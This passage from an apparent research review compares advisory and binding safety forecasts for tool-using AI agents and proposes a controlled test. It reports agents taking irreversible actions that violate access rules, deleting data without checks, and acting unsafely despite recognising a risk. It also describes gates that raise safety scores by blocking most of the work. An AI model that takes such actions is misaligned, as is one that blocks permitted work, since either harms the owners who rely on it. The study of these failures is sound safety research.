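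### Advisory and binding forecasts

Zhao and colleagues measured safety using newer models and SafePred's forecasting method. They compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent had no forecasts. In the advisory arrangement, it could request a forecast but did not have to follow it. In the binding arrangement, the guardrail checked each eligible action and sent risky ones back for revision.

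They used two sets of simulated tasks. HarnessAudit contains digital workflows and scores agents from 0 to 100 on how well they stay within their permissions and how much of the task they complete. IS-Bench contains household tasks, and the table gives the percentage that the agent was confirmed to have completed safely. Each cell lists the results without forecasts, then with advisory forecasts, then with binding forecasts.

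| Acting model | Digital workflows: safety | Digital workflows: completion | Household tasks: safe and complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

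In the digital workflows, binding forecasts improved safety for all four models, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Completion hardly changed for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell by 8.4 points for GLM-5.3-Flash. Advisory forecasts had no consistent effect. In the household tasks, binding forecasts clearly helped only Gemini-3.7-Flash.

Some of these differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested a forecast in the household tasks, yet its score was 5.5 points lower when forecasts were available. In the digital workflows, Qwen3.5-27B scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 for safety in three separate sets of runs without forecasts. The 2.7-point gain for Gemini-3.7-Flash is therefore uncertain, while the gains of 8 and 10 points for Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash are more convincing.

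The binding arrangement raised average token use per digital workflow from about 135,000 to 850,000, a factor of 6.31. In the household tasks, average use rose by a factor of 3.15. Each check processes the task's history and policies again, and each blocked action leads to another proposal and another check. DreamGuard's small specialised model needs much less time per check.

Agents that requested advice in the digital workflows changed their next action in 88 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the model. However, only 0 to 20 percent of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one.

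In several runs, the agent treated a favourable forecast as permission. One agent drafted a compliance report and asked for a forecast because filing the report would be irreversible. The forecast gave a risk of zero and the agent filed the report, but the benchmark recorded an access rule violation.

A check that can block actions can also fail. In one household task, an agent had to pour water from a kettle next to a live power strip. The guardrail blocked this and returned an instruction to switch off the strip, but the simulated strip had no working switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the forecasting model recorded that the strip was still live but rated the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7. The guardrail therefore allowed the action, and the run failed both the safety check and the task.

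### Missed risks at longer horizons

Zhao and colleagues also tested forecasts on recorded runs, where the forecasts couldn't influence the agent. Seven models predicted whether the proposed action, or a particular later action, would be risky. They looked at up to six actions in the digital workflows and three in the household tasks.

Accuracy, the share of all forecasts that are right, can hide serious failures in such a test. If 20 of 1,000 snapshot deletions destroy records, a model that labels every deletion safe is 98 percent accurate, but its recall, the share of risky actions it flags, is zero. Several tested models had fairly high accuracy but low recall. Recall often fell after the first action, although it stayed fairly stable for a few models and recovered later for some.

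Part of this fall may be unavoidable. The models had to answer yes or no about one action in one recorded continuation, but the agent could have continued differently. Suppose a model correctly estimates a 30 percent chance that the third action will break a rule. It would answer no, and the test would count a missed risk whenever the recorded agent did break the rule. If the models had stated probabilities, a proper scoring rule could have rewarded the 30 percent estimate over an answer of "no risk".

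### A gate that blocks the work

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of a forecast matters by altering the forecasts in the binding arrangement. Some alterations removed or damaged the explanation but kept the model's judgment of whether the action was risky. With an irrelevant explanation, Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, but its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Gemini-3.7-Flash did worse on both measures.

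The safety gain for Qwen3.5-27B therefore didn't depend on a useful explanation. The forecast may still have contributed to it, because the gate enforced the original verdict. The explanation seems to have mattered mainly for helping the agent find another way to finish the task.

When the researchers also reversed the verdict, safety scores for the three models they tested rose to between 87 and 100, and completion scores fell to between 5 and 20. Most proposed actions are presumably harmless, so reversing the verdict blocks most of them and leaves the agent few chances to break rules.

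The same effect appears in the snapshot example. Suppose the agent wants to delete 1,000 sets of snapshots in the same proportions as before, so 80 contain needed records that have another copy and 20 contain the only copy. The table compares four gates, with a blocked deletion valued at zero.

| Gate | Sets deleted | Permanent losses | Losses per 100 deletions | Average value per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
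| None | 1,000 | 20 | 2 | −12.6 |
| Blocks half of the deletions at random | 500 | 10 | 2 | −6.3 |
| Blocks everything | 0 | 0 | no deletions | 0 |
| Blocks only the sets that somebody needs | 900 | 0 | 0 | +9.0 |

A gate that ignores the forecast and blocks actions by coin toss halves the losses, but it also halves the work done, and each deletion it allows is as dangerous as before. Any report on a guardrail's safety therefore has to include how much work the agent completed, preferably with the share of tasks it completed safely.

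Zhao and colleagues also replaced the forecast with the real result of running the action in a separate copy of the environment. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, this raised safety from 72.2 to 82.4 and completion from 88.2 to 89.7, so better information about consequences can improve both. It didn't improve safety for the other two models. The test run covers only the action under review, so an agent can still break a rule in a later step.

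### Knowing a risk and acting on it

An agent may also identify an action as risky without any simulation and still take it. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in three ways, using 328 risky runs from ToolEmu, the benchmark with simulated tools. They first described each situation in general terms and asked the model whether the action was risky. In one example, which is close to the storage agent's situation, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they are important. The researchers then showed the model the full record of the run and asked the same question. Finally, they placed the model in the run just before the risky action and let it choose what to do.

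The nine models recognised the risk in at least 98 percent of the general descriptions and in 60 to 88 percent of the full records. When they had to act, they behaved safely in only 5 to 26 percent of cases. GPT-4o, for example, scored 99.7, 81.1 and 9.1 percent on these three measures.

The gap is probably real, but it is smaller than the figures suggest. All the cases were risky, so a model that calls everything risky would pass both question tests. The cases also came from runs in which earlier agents had already behaved dangerously, so the low rate of safe behaviour doesn't apply to ordinary tasks. All the models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

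Tang and colleagues then used the same model a second time as a separate checker. Before each action, the checker summarised the situation in general terms, judged the risk and sent dangerous proposals back with criticism. For the eight models they tested with the checker, the average rate of safe behaviour rose from 14 to 69 percent. Adding only safety instructions to the prompt raised it to about 45 percent. Every model's helpfulness score was also higher with the checker than with the ordinary prompt, so the safety gain didn't come from stopping the work.

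This complicates the case for simulation because the checker had no separate world model, although judging risk involves some thought about consequences. A predictive guardrail also reviews each action, so some of its benefit may come from the review rather than the forecast. SafePred's tests partly control for this by including HarmonyGuard, which reviews actions without forecasting. SafePred did better than HarmonyGuard, but it also revised the agent's plan, so forecasting may not explain the whole difference.

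### A comparison that would test several futures

No study discussed here tests whether simulating several futures with probabilities would make a tool-using agent safer than simulating a single future. SafePred's successes and the disappointing results of Zhao and colleagues both come from single forecasts. The agents with an accurate simulator also received one result per call, and Tang and colleagues used no separate forecasts. Sun and colleagues simulated several chains of events, but without numerical probabilities, and they tested only advice. Pham and colleagues found gains from several futures with probabilities, but in conversations between language models.

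There are reasons to expect that simulating several outcomes would make agents safer. An agent that treats a forecast of zero risk as permission to act might be more careful if it saw a 2 percent chance of permanent loss. Even if the agent ignored the explanation, the gate could compare this probability directly with the owner's limit. But agents that misread one simulated result may do even worse with five. If the probabilities are as inaccurate as those of current video models, they could also make the agent confident about the wrong action.

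A fair comparison would give the same agent the same tasks under the following conditions.

| Condition | What the agent and the gate receive | What the condition helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Nothing | The agent's ordinary behaviour |
| Second look | A review of the action without a forecast | The benefit of reviewing the action again |
| One forecast | The most likely future | The benefit of forecasting beyond a second look |
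| Several futures | A list of possible outcomes without probabilities | The benefit of knowing the alternatives |
| Futures with probabilities | The same list with a probability for each outcome | The benefit of the probabilities |
| Swapped forecasts | Futures and probabilities that belong to another task | Whether the content of the forecast matters |

All the conditions except "no check" should have the same token budget, because otherwise an improvement could come from extra computation. The gate should apply the same limit on permanent loss in every condition where it has a forecast. The tasks have to differ in what the agent can see, such as whether the backup list shows a second copy, because swapping forecasts would change nothing if every task had the same one.

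The test must also let the agent respond sensibly to a risk. For the snapshots, the agent should be able to search the access logs, archive the data or ask the owner. If it can only delete or stop, the test can't show whether a forecast leads to a useful check or just makes the agent stop.

Such a test needs many cases because losses are rare. Suppose that the snapshots hold the only copy of needed records in 2 percent of cases, and that in those cases the agent deletes them 80 percent of the time with one forecast and 40 percent of the time with several. The overall loss rates are then 1.6 and 0.8 percent. Developers would need about 2,900 unselected cases per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

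If developers test the dangerous cases separately, a few dozen per condition are enough, and they can multiply the share of losses by 0.02 to get the overall rate. This works only if neither the agent nor the simulator can detect that dangerous cases are unusually common in the test. Developers also need harmless cases to measure lost work, and they have to follow each case to the end of the horizon.
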